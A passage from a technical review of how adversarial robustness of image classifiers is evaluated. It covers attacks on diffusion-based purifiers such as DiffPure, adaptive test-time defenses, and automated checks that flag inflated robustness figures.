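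The same pattern appeared on real images. BaRT applies randomly selected transformations to each image, up to 25 in its original form. Gao and colleagues tested it with up to six on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a majority vote over 500 draws. Retraining raised the model's accuracy on unaltered images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Against randomized smoothing with noise levels of 0.3 and above, targeted attacks almost always failed before retraining but succeeded much more often afterward.

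The argument assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the randomness and can make many attempts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that randomness hinders an attacker who can send only a few queries and doesn't know which transformations the model applies. They also do not rule out defenses whose randomness affects only adversarial inputs.

Designers have continued to build randomness into more complicated defenses. Zhang and co-authors broke one of them, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, in 2024. Diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, is harder to test because each gradient takes a lot of computation.

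## Purification and defenses that adapt at test time

ME-Net cleans an image by rebuilding it from part of its pixels. Newer purification defenses use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known one, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It works with a classifier that was not trained on adversarial examples. In its first evaluation, it still beat every adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the comparison by at least 5 points. Later attacks at the same budget lowered its robust accuracy by another 24 points, mainly because they used better gradients.

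### How DiffPure cleans an image

1. Add random noise to the image $x$:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is normally distributed and α falls as the diffusion time $t^*$ grows. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$ on a scale where 1 is pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on pixel values between −1 and 1, five times the largest change that the 8/255 budget allows.

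2. Remove the noise in 100 small steps. At each step, a large network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which the image would become more typical of the training data. The purifier moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x_t + 2\,s_\theta(x_t,t)\big]\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta}\;z ,$$

where β(t) is the noise rate and Δ = 0.001.

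3. Classify the result.

The noise is meant to mask the adversarial change while leaving the picture recognizable. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of ordinary and adversarial images get closer as noise is added. But the proof doesn't establish how close they are at $t^* = 0.1$, and with much more noise the classifier can no longer recognize the picture. Purification is also slow. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds on a single graphics card, 190 times as long as without DiffPure.

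### Why the gradient is hard to get

Every operation in DiffPure is differentiable, so in principle an attacker can run PGD on the whole defense, but backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every network call in memory. A 40 GB graphics card can hold the results of about 20 calls, and DiffPure makes 100. The gradient also passes through thousands of layers, where it can shrink toward zero or grow extremely large, and it changes with every random draw.

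Designers of earlier purifiers had used BPDA to avoid the problem, treating the purifier as the identity on the backward pass. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the first. The method retraces the path from the cleaned image back to the noisy one, so it doesn't need to store the steps in between. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver retraces the path accurately. Nie and colleagues checked this on a single normally distributed number, for which they knew the exact answer. The error shrank as the steps got smaller, but this is weak evidence that the gradient is accurate for a chain of 100 large networks.

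AutoAttack, using adjoint gradients and 20 random draws per step, left DiffPure with 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 test images. Square Attack left it with 85.42%. Nie and colleagues took the higher figure as a sign that DiffPure doesn't mask gradients, but this check is weak for a randomized defense because randomness hinders Square Attack too.

Their results also suggested that the randomness mattered more than the cleaning. When they made the reverse process deterministic, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) supports this with attacks in a deterministic setting. It concludes that purifiers rely on randomness to avoid effective attack directions and can't remove the adversarial changes.

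### Better gradients and a simpler attack

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they built a 20-step surrogate purifier, short enough for ordinary backpropagation, and used its gradients to attack the full 100-step defense.

The table shows results for DiffPure with the same classifier architecture on CIFAR-10:

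| Attack | ε | Gradient | Draws per step | Scored on | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA (Lee and Kim) | 8/255 | Identity | 20 | One purification | 81.45% |
| PGD (Lee and Kim) | 8/255 | Adjoint | 20 | One purification | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack (Nie and colleagues) | 8/255 | Adjoint | 20 | One purification | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack (Lee and Kim) | 8/255 | Surrogate | 20 | One purification | 63.60% |
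| PGD (Lee and Kim) | 8/255 | Surrogate | 20 | One purification | 46.84% |

Switching from adjoint to surrogate gradients strengthened PGD by 27.5 points but AutoAttack by only 7. AutoAttack had been the stronger attack, but after the switch PGD was stronger by almost 17 points. An evaluation that corrected the gradient but used only AutoAttack, the standard tool, would have missed most of the effect.

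The surrogate's gradients are approximations too. When it used ten steps instead of 20, PGD left 50.12% accuracy, and with four steps 62.93%. To compare the adjoint method with exact gradients, Lee and Kim used a deterministic purifier that needs only ten steps. PGD left 70.47% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. The adjoint method can work, since Nie and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 39.86% with it on their own deterministic version. The accuracy of its gradients probably depends on the solver and its step size.

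#### Why AutoAttack falls behind

AutoAttack was weaker than PGD even though both computed 4,000 gradients per image. AutoAttack's randomized version runs APGD twice for 100 steps each, and Lee and Kim ran PGD once for 200 steps, both with 20 draws per step. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, also reports that PGD is stronger when both attacks use full gradients, and suggests that randomness disturbs APGD's automatic step size. On a randomized model, a good step can appear to lower the loss because of an unlucky draw, so APGD may shorten its steps long before it stops making progress. PGD keeps its step size and averages out the noise over many steps, as Gao and colleagues found for simpler randomized defenses.

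Results on an older purifier, ADP, fit this explanation. ADP adds noise once and then cleans the image in at most ten deterministic steps, so an attacker can compute exact gradients. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 33.48% with PGD and 59.53% with AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) ran APGD for ten steps, averaged 200 random draws at each step, and got 33.7%. APGD therefore matched PGD once it averaged enough draws to measure its progress reliably, although the two groups used different test images.

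The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. One adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. DiffPure looks equally robust under AutoAttack alone, but it is 16.5 points worse when each model is scored by its lowest accuracy across attacks. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) also reports purification ahead under AutoAttack and adversarial training ahead under PGD.

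#### What BPDA failed to notice

GDMP is a purifier that guides each cleaning step so that the result stays similar to the input image. Its designers tested it with BPDA. Lee and Kim compared three versions:

| Guidance | Accuracy without attack | BPDA | PGD, surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Small squared difference from the input | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
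| High structural similarity to the input | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

When the attack uses better gradients than BPDA's, the version that is most accurate on ordinary images has almost no robustness. This makes sense because guidance pulls the output toward the input, which is the adversarial image, and so helps preserve the adversarial change. Under BPDA, however, the three versions look equally robust, so guidance seems to improve accuracy without reducing robustness.

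Nie and colleagues had also found that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim found the opposite under PGD, where one such classifier had 69.03% accuracy on its own and 58.24% behind a purifier, even though the purifier had to remove only a moderate amount of noise.

### Exact gradients through a long purifier

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) got around the memory limit without shortening the purifier. The attack runs the purifier forward and stores only the image after each step. It then goes backward through the steps, rerunning each one from its stored image, computing the gradient through it and discarding the internal results. Only the stored images take up more memory as the purifier gets longer, and they are small, but the attack has to run each step twice.

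They also added a loss inside the purifier. A classification loss sits at the end of the chain, and its gradient may vanish before it reaches the input. Their additional loss is

$$L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,w(t)\; d(x_t, x'_t)\,\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while the purifier adds noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same time while it removes noise, $d$ is a distance and $w$ a weight. Raising this loss pushes the purifier away from a faithful reconstruction. Applying it at times spread evenly over the process worked better than applying it only near the beginning or the end.

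DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by over 20 points compared with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by over 10 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Its new loss may not account for most of this improvement, since Lee and Kim got a drop of 27.5 points by changing only the gradient, using ordinary PGD and no intermediate loss.

### Averaging over purifications that disagree

EOT assumes that one change to the image can fool most random versions of the defense. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this assumption often fails for purifiers. Suppose brightening a pixel fools the classifier after half of all purifications, and darkening it does so after the other half. The gradients then average to zero and the attack makes no progress, although either change would succeed half of the time.

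Their attack looks for the largest group of purifications that one change can fool, and concentrates on it:

1. Purify the current image several times and compute the loss for each result.
2. Estimate which purifications a single change could fool together, and give those a higher weight $q_i$.
3. Combine the gradients with these weights, take an attack step and repeat.

To save time, the attack backpropagates through only one purification $\hat\phi$, which it picks as representative:

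$$\sum_i q_i \nabla_x L_i \;\approx\; J_{\hat\phi}(x)^{\top} \sum_i q_i \nabla_{\phi_i} L_i .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th purified image, $L_i$ is its loss, and $J_{\hat\phi}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the chosen purification. The gradients on the right take little compute because they pass only through the classifier. BPDA would replace $J_{\hat\phi}$ with the identity, so this method needs one more backward pass than BPDA but keeps some information about the purifier.

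Wang and colleagues also changed the scoring to account for attackers who submit the same image repeatedly. They report the average accuracy over purifications as well as the share of images that the model gets right on all ten. These are their results for DiffPure at a budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Average over purifications | Right on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 76.27% | 40.82% |
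| DiffAttack with AutoAttack | 71.52% | 40.04% |
| PGD | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

Strict scoring lowers DiffPure's accuracy under PGD by 28.8 points, while the new way of combining gradients lowers it by 3.2 points under average scoring and 5.9 under strict scoring. But strict scoring also lowers DiffPure's accuracy by 14.4 points without any attack, because the purifier sometimes ruins an ordinary image. Part of the 28.8-point drop therefore comes from the purifier's unreliability. The difference between good and bad gradients is also not visible under strict scoring, where BPDA does as well as PGD.

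DiffHammer is also faster than PGD. It needed 26 iterations to get within 90% of the best average score, while PGD needed 125. PGD did slightly better than DiffAttack with AutoAttack on that score, which is further evidence that a special loss adds little once the gradients are good.

At 8/255, the attack fooled DiffPure on some purifications but not others for 46.3% of images. Wang and colleagues report that scoring each image on one purification overstates robustness by 17.9 points compared with letting the attacker submit it ten times. They give 41.7% for one purification and 59.6% for ten. These figures can't be correct as robust accuracies, because extra attempts can only help the attacker. They may be swapped, or they may be attack success rates.

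The gains from gradients and from scoring can't be added together because the experiments used different budgets and attacks. At 8/255, switching from adjoint to surrogate gradients gained 27.5 points under PGD, and strict scoring gained about 18. Extra averaging seems to matter less for DiffPure than for ADP. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy stopped falling after five draws per step, but they used AutoAttack and adjoint gradients, which may have hidden a benefit from further draws.

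### DiffBreak and the purifiers that followed

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, identify the same two weaknesses in earlier evaluations, inaccurate gradients and scoring on a single random purification. They conclude that the defense collapses once an evaluation corrects both. They also dispute the premise that a purifier moves any image back toward realistic, correctly labeled ones. They argue that a gradient attack on the full defense mainly manipulates the diffusion model, which then produces adversarial images itself.

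Nie and colleagues had tried to attack the diffusion model alone by making its output differ as much as possible from its input. Accuracy under this attack was 85.04%, compared with 75.91% when APGD attacked the diffusion model and classifier together. The two findings are compatible because an attack that only maximizes the change in the output isn't directed toward another class, whereas an attacker can use the classifier's loss to find changes that make misclassification more likely. The earlier test also relied on adjoint gradients.

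DiffBreak includes a second attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a norm. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, reports that this attack reduces the robust accuracy of a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0%. The result isn't comparable with figures at 8/255, because the attack is allowed to change pixel values by more than that. But it shows that DiffPure has no general ability to remove unusual changes, which was one of its claimed advantages over adversarial training.

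*TARO* reports that the new purifier stays substantially more robust against the low-frequency attack. The purifier also held up better than a competing one against adversarial images made on the DiffPure version. This transfer test is the weaker evidence, since those images were tuned to a different cleaning process. The defense's own designers ran both tests, and designers in this field have often been too optimistic about their defenses.

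Some designers have adopted the stronger tests. *ADBM* matches the attack to the defense, using mainly PGD with EOT on purifiers and AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks. It reports better robustness than DiffPure under every attack tested. Other designs complicate the attack. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the amount of noise for each image based on the size of the diffusion model's estimated direction. A complete attack then has to account for how each change to the image affects both the amount of noise and the cleaning.

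### Nine defenses that optimize during inference

DiffPure runs a long computation to change each input before classifying it. Croce and colleagues studied a broader group, adaptive test-time defenses, which run an optimization or another iterative procedure for every input. Some change the image, and others change the model's weights or internal activations. They evaluated nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10 and compared each with its base model, the same classifier without the test-time procedure. The budget was 8/255 unless the table lists another.

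| Defense | What it does at test time | Reported | Croce and colleagues | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Adversary | Raises the model's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the summed loss over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Natural supervision | Makes the image agree with altered copies of itself | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SODEF | Passes features through a stabilizing differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
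| AID-Purifier | Makes the image look unaltered to a second network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| ADP | Cleans the image with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step toward images that a second network accepts | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Closed-loop control (2/255) | Corrects activations inside the network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

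None of the five defenses built on a robust base model improved it, and four made it worse. The other four gained between 3.7 and 33.7 points over a base model with little or no robustness, but all ended up well below a good adversarially trained network. Inference took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the base model. (For closed-loop control, the 34.5% is the team's own reproduction of the original attack; the designers had reported 50%.)

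#### A default setting that made AutoAttack look weak

Several designers attacked only the base model and then tested the resulting images on the full defense. AutoAttack is a poor choice for such a transfer attack because it returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example or if the model already misclassifies the original. On a base model with 54% robust accuracy, more than half of the images it returns are therefore unaltered. It also doesn't increase the model's confidence in a mistake once it has found one, although confident mistakes are more likely to transfer.

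Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD with several losses and kept the image with the highest loss, even when it didn't fool the base model. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on the transferred AutoAttack images and 52.2% on the APGD images. On the natural-supervision defense, the same change lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 63.9%. Attacking that defense directly, with BPDA for the optimization and 16 draws to handle the defense's randomness, lowered accuracy to 58.4%.

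AutoAttack can also do well once someone has fixed the gradients, as it did on SODEF. SODEF's designers had used adjoint gradients, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76%. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack with direct backpropagation and got 49.28%, lower than the 52.2% from the expert's transfer attack. SODEF is deterministic, so random variation did not interfere with APGD's step-size rule. The test images may have differed, but the result suggests that AutoAttack had lacked only a usable gradient.

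#### Breaks that needed an argument about the defense

Anti-Adversary changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its original prediction. This almost never alters the prediction, so the defense has the same decision boundary as its base model and can't be more robust. It does flatten the loss, which hinders both PGD and Square Attack. Croce and colleagues confirmed the argument with RayS, an attack that uses only the final label. After 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defense. Adversarial images generated with APGD on the base model lowered both figures to 63.7%.

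Self-supervised purification runs five PGD steps at each of eleven strengths and keeps the best result. Standard BPDA would approximate the gradient using only the final cleaned image. Croce and colleagues got a better approximation by also averaging in the gradients at the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed the whole sequence of images toward misclassification. This reduced accuracy to 3.7% after 1,000 iterations. In the original evaluation, a single-step attack had often beaten PGD, which was one warning sign.

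### Could a component search find these attacks?

Croce and colleagues observed that the best attack differed from case to case, but that its main elements came from earlier work, so the hard part was finding the right combination. A³ was designed to do this. Yao and colleagues published A³ a year before DiffPure appeared, and it is unclear whether anyone has run A³ or a similar search on a diffusion purifier or on these nine defenses.

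A³'s search space includes some of the hand-crafted attacks. Anti-Adversary's optimization takes in one image and returns another, so A³'s layer removal could delete it. The attacker would then only need to attack the base model, which was enough to break this defense. A³ can also use the identity function as a stand-in and average over random draws, which covers most of the attack on natural supervision.

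DiffPure is harder to attack with A³'s available repairs. One repair removes the purifier and attacks the bare classifier, but when Nie and colleagues transferred AutoAttack images made this way, DiffPure still classified 89.58% correctly. Replacing the purifier with the identity only when computing gradients leaves accuracy at about 81%. A³'s other stand-ins have one or two convolutional layers, which are unlikely to approximate 100 steps of a diffusion model. A³ doesn't include Lee and Kim's shortened purifier or Kang and colleagues' stepwise backpropagation. A person could add a rule that shortens any loop in the defense, and the search could then try different lengths. A³ could also choose PGD over APGD on its own.

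The larger obstacle is computation. A³ usually allows 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, less than DiffPure needed to classify one image on Nie and colleagues' hardware. Even if the limit were raised, the search would take too long to be practical on one graphics card. Lee and Kim estimate that one evaluation on 512 images, with 30 network calls per purification, takes almost ten days on a modern card. A full A³ search runs up to 38,400 single-image attacks, equivalent to 75 such evaluations, and would take about two years on the same card. Lee and Kim avoided most of that computation because they suspected the adjoint gradients from the start and had only a few alternatives to test.

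## Automatic warnings that a robustness figure is too high

Experts often begin by doubting a robustness figure, as Lee and Kim did with DiffPure. Such doubt may come from a result that a working attack would not produce, and programs can now detect some of these results. Their warnings don't lower robust accuracy, but a tester can learn from them that the figure may be too high and sometimes which repair to try.

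### The signs experts use

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

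An attack should succeed if its budget is large enough. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a budget of ε = 0.5 in $\ell_\infty$ lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray. The model gives that gray image one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Any higher figure at that budget means that the attack failed. True robust accuracy also can't rise as the budget grows, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that APGD's results on one ballot-reading network were not monotonic in ε.

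Tramèr and colleagues also looked for attacks run with too few steps, as with Ensemble Diversity, and for different attacks that gave suspiciously similar results, as with Mixup Inference.

Designers then began to use the signs as a checklist. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, reports that black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones on its defense, to help argue that the defense doesn't mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) countered this use with a defense that passes all five checks even though its robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients. Passing the checks therefore doesn't show that an attack was strong enough, though failing one can still be a reason to doubt it.

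### AutoAttack's warnings

Since September 2021, AutoAttack has included checks for defenses that it may not evaluate properly:

| Warning | What the program looks for | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Different outputs when the model sees the same images again | Average gradients over random draws |
| Softmax outputs | Outputs that are probabilities instead of logits | Give the attack the logits |
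| Zero gradients | Images on which the loss has no slope at all | Find the step that blocks the gradient and replace it, or change the loss |
| Optimization at inference | Gradient computations while the model is classifying | Design an attack for the defense |
| Square Attack | A drop of more than 0.2 points below what the white-box attacks achieved | Suspect gradient masking, and run Square Attack for longer |

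Another check concerns the number of classes, since the DLR loss needs at least three logits.

The check for optimization has a narrow target. DiffPure's long cleaning process doesn't compute gradients, so AutoAttack would probably warn only about its randomness.

After a warning, AutoAttack still runs and returns a figure. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) calls the randomness warning "easy-to-miss" and reports that its own evaluation went wrong when AutoAttack failed on a simple randomized ensemble. The warning suggests switching to the version for randomized models, but this remedy is incomplete because the released version runs only APGD, with two losses, and omits the Square Attack that Croce and Hein had included in their own tests. A tester who switches therefore loses the only attack that needs no gradients, along with the warning that depends on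 that attack.

Croce and colleagues added the Square Attack warning because of k-Winners-Take-All. After the white-box attacks had finished on that defense, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and by another 11 with 30 restarts. The warning's threshold is only 0.2 points, or 20 images out of 10,000, so false alarms are likely. On the certified MNIST network, Square Attack lowered accuracy almost a point further than any of the other three attacks, which would probably trigger the warning. That would be a false alarm, because the proven bound shows that AutoAttack's figure for that network is nearly exact.

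Failing to flag an inflated robustness figure is a more serious error than a false warning. Square Attack does badly on JEM and on most randomized models, so it can't expose gradient masking in them. If no warning appears, that means only that one short black-box attack found little that the white-box attacks had missed.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench's three conditions for entry match the warnings about zero gradients, randomness and optimization at inference, and Croce and colleagues give a reason for each. BPDA can handle zero gradients, but choosing the approximation it uses is hard to standardize. Randomness adds noise to every attack and changes the definition of robust accuracy. An optimization loop makes backpropagation difficult or very computationally intensive, and usually requires a hand-written loss. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and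 intend to relax them if reliable standard attacks appear.

New entries also need a public paper and a checkpoint, which the designers may share privately. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a model using the designers' own AutoAttack figure, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if the designers don't provide a checkpoint.

Anyone can submit the result of another attack to the leaderboard. It shows AutoAttack's figure in one column and the lowest known figure in another, so an expert's result corrects the entry without replacing the standard measurement. If AutoAttack raises its warning, the maintainers mark the entry as potentially unreliable, run their own adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same. When they described this procedure, k-Winners-Take-All was the only marked entry. The system relies on volunteers, and Croce and colleagues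 point out that an earlier site, RobustML, received too few outside evaluations to stay current.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

The evaluation guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 didn't prevent the thirteen failures of 2020. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, blame the difficulty of applying such advice, and turn part of it into six measurements that a program can make on a gradient attack:

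| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes sharply between almost identical images | Average over random draws or noisy copies |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
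| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving at the end | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the surrogate but not the real defense | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

For unstable predictions, the program draws 100 points very close to the image and computes

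$$V = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at a nearby point. It warns if $V$ is at least 10%. The average was 41% on k-Winners-Take-All and 0.06% on an adversarially trained network, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

To detect incomplete optimization, the program calculates how much of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps, and warns if that share reaches 1%. If the loss improved by 8 during the run and 0.4 of that came in the last ten steps, the share is 5% and the attack should continue. The original evaluation of Ensemble Diversity used only ten steps, so the share was 100%.

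Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. It causes the code to discard successful attacks, and fixing it requires no new idea about the defense.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attacks on seven defenses, ran APGD with two losses, and then applied the remedies. All figures are robust accuracies on 100 images:

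| Defense | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% | Use logits instead of probabilities |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% | Average over 2,000 noisy copies |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% | Average over noisy copies |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 steps instead of 10 |
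| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector only) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% | More steps, with normalized gradients |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% | BPDA, and aim for confident mistakes |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% | More steps, and avoid the rejection class |

For the JPEG defense, the first three figures come from attacks crafted on the network without the compression and then transferred to the full defense. Nobody had previously broken Deep Neural Rejection, which adds an extra class for suspicious inputs.

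Whenever APGD left accuracy far higher than the repaired attack did, at least one indicator gave a warning. Two indicators still gave warnings for k-Winners-Take-All after the repairs. These warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues' attack had reduced the defense's accuracy to less than 0.2%. No indicator gave a warning for an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%.

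#### A warning that may be too sensitive

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six more published models, most from RobustBench. The unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

Other results support this conclusion for only one of the six models, the one trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training. The unconstrained attack failed on all ten images tested on this model, and A³ later measured its robust accuracy at about 50 points below AutoAttack's figure. But three of the other models use extra unlabeled images, perturbed weights or compression during adversarial training, and AutoAttack and A³ agree to within 0.03 points on networks of these kinds. An attack can apparently get stuck at very large perturbation budgets and still work well at 8/255.

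The number of images on which the attack fails doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Without a limit, the original attack on Ensemble Diversity failed on only three of ten images, yet the robustness figure it produced was 48 points too high.

The first four remedies are fairly mechanical, but a person has to carry out the last two. A program can detect that an attack doesn't transfer to the full defense, but this doesn't identify a loss that would make it transfer. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the six indicators is triggered, because the indicators cover only known kinds of failure.

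### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last, so that whatever hinders the attack stays in place.
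2. Draw 999 slightly altered versions of the image from inside the budget, and one from its outer edge.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, which must put the original and the 999 versions in one class and the edge version in the other. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new model. The edge version is a valid adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak.
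5. Try random changes as well. If they succeed about as often as the attack, the test was too easy.

They also rescale the new layer's outputs to the range of the original logits, because an attack that fails on very large logits should fail the test too. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

A detector requires two tests. In the first, the detector must accept the planted example. But the detector may reject almost nothing in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores it could succeed. The second test therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

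Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, six of which are also among Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen. The original attacks failed on eleven. Nobody had yet broken two of these:

- **A defense that guides training with a teacher network.** Its attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. After fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and colleagues reached a perfect score on the test and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
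- **ML-LOO, a detector.** Its attack ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. A new attack that copied the features of an ordinary image scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

In both cases, the failed test led to a better attack, but people had to find the cause and write the repair.

#### What the test misses

The test passed two flawed evaluations. One was EMPIR's, which attacked the label that the model predicted instead of the correct one. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could push it back to the right answer. The planted problem can't reveal this mistake, because the new model classifies every original image correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the mistake to a bug in how a program calls a working function.

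The other was the evaluation of feature scattering. Random changes found the planted example more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner versions, so passing the test was only weak evidence that the evaluation was sound.

Moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted example makes the test harder because it leaves fewer adversarial images to find. On one defense, this lowered the scores of two weaker attacks, while FAB, which reduced robust accuracy on the real model to 0.71%, kept a perfect score. The drawback is that a planted example can be harder to find than the natural ones. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot defense failed the test, although it had already succeeded on 100% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues take the failed test as a hint that a stronger attack exists, but such an attack could hardly lower the defense's accuracy further.

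The construction depends on the model's last layer. It works directly when that layer is linear, and Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to the defenses Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy and Error Correcting Codes. A classifier built from generative models might need an entirely different test.

### Which signs a program can check

| Expert's sign | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget, or an unlimited attack fails | Pintor and colleagues' unconstrained attack |
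| A black-box attack beats the white-box attacks | AutoAttack's Square Attack warning |
| Too few steps to converge | Share of the improvement in the last ten steps |
| Similar attacks give very different results | Easy to compute, but none of these tools issues a warning |
| The attack ignores part of the defense | Transfer failure, or the two planted-example tests for detectors |
| The code doesn't match the paper | None of these tools |

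Comparing similar attacks would have helped flag the robustness figure for feature scattering as too high. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack's two versions of APGD differed by 27 points on that defense, but by only about 2 points on the network trained with extra unlabeled images. AutoAttack already provides the measurements needed for such a warning, though someone would have to choose the threshold.

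### Newer diagnostics

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studies TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that sometimes produces masked gradients by accident. One of its measures, FOSC, indicates how far an attack is from a point where no small allowed step would raise the loss. In unstable training runs, FOSC changed sharply while accuracy under ten-step PGD moved only slightly, so FOSC can reveal a problem that is hard to see in the accuracy curve.

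*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) runs a screening step before the expensive attacks and reports that it detects 92% of cases of gradient masking. But Talluri chose the threshold on the same 12 configurations, so this rate is weak evidence of how well the step works on new defenses. The tool's version of FOSC is the average size of the gradient, and it treats large values as a sign of masking. A defense with zero gradients would pass that check, and only the tool's other two signals, a gap between white-box and black-box results and sensitivity to noise, could catch it. On ten RobustBench models, the gradient check flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. Talluri treats this as support for the check, but masking makes a robustness figure too high, so a low figure isn't evidence of masking.

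Smooth optimization doesn't show that a model is robust either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images for each of several small clothing classifiers. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first mistake distinguished these networks better, but counting those steps is close to measuring robust accuracy itself.

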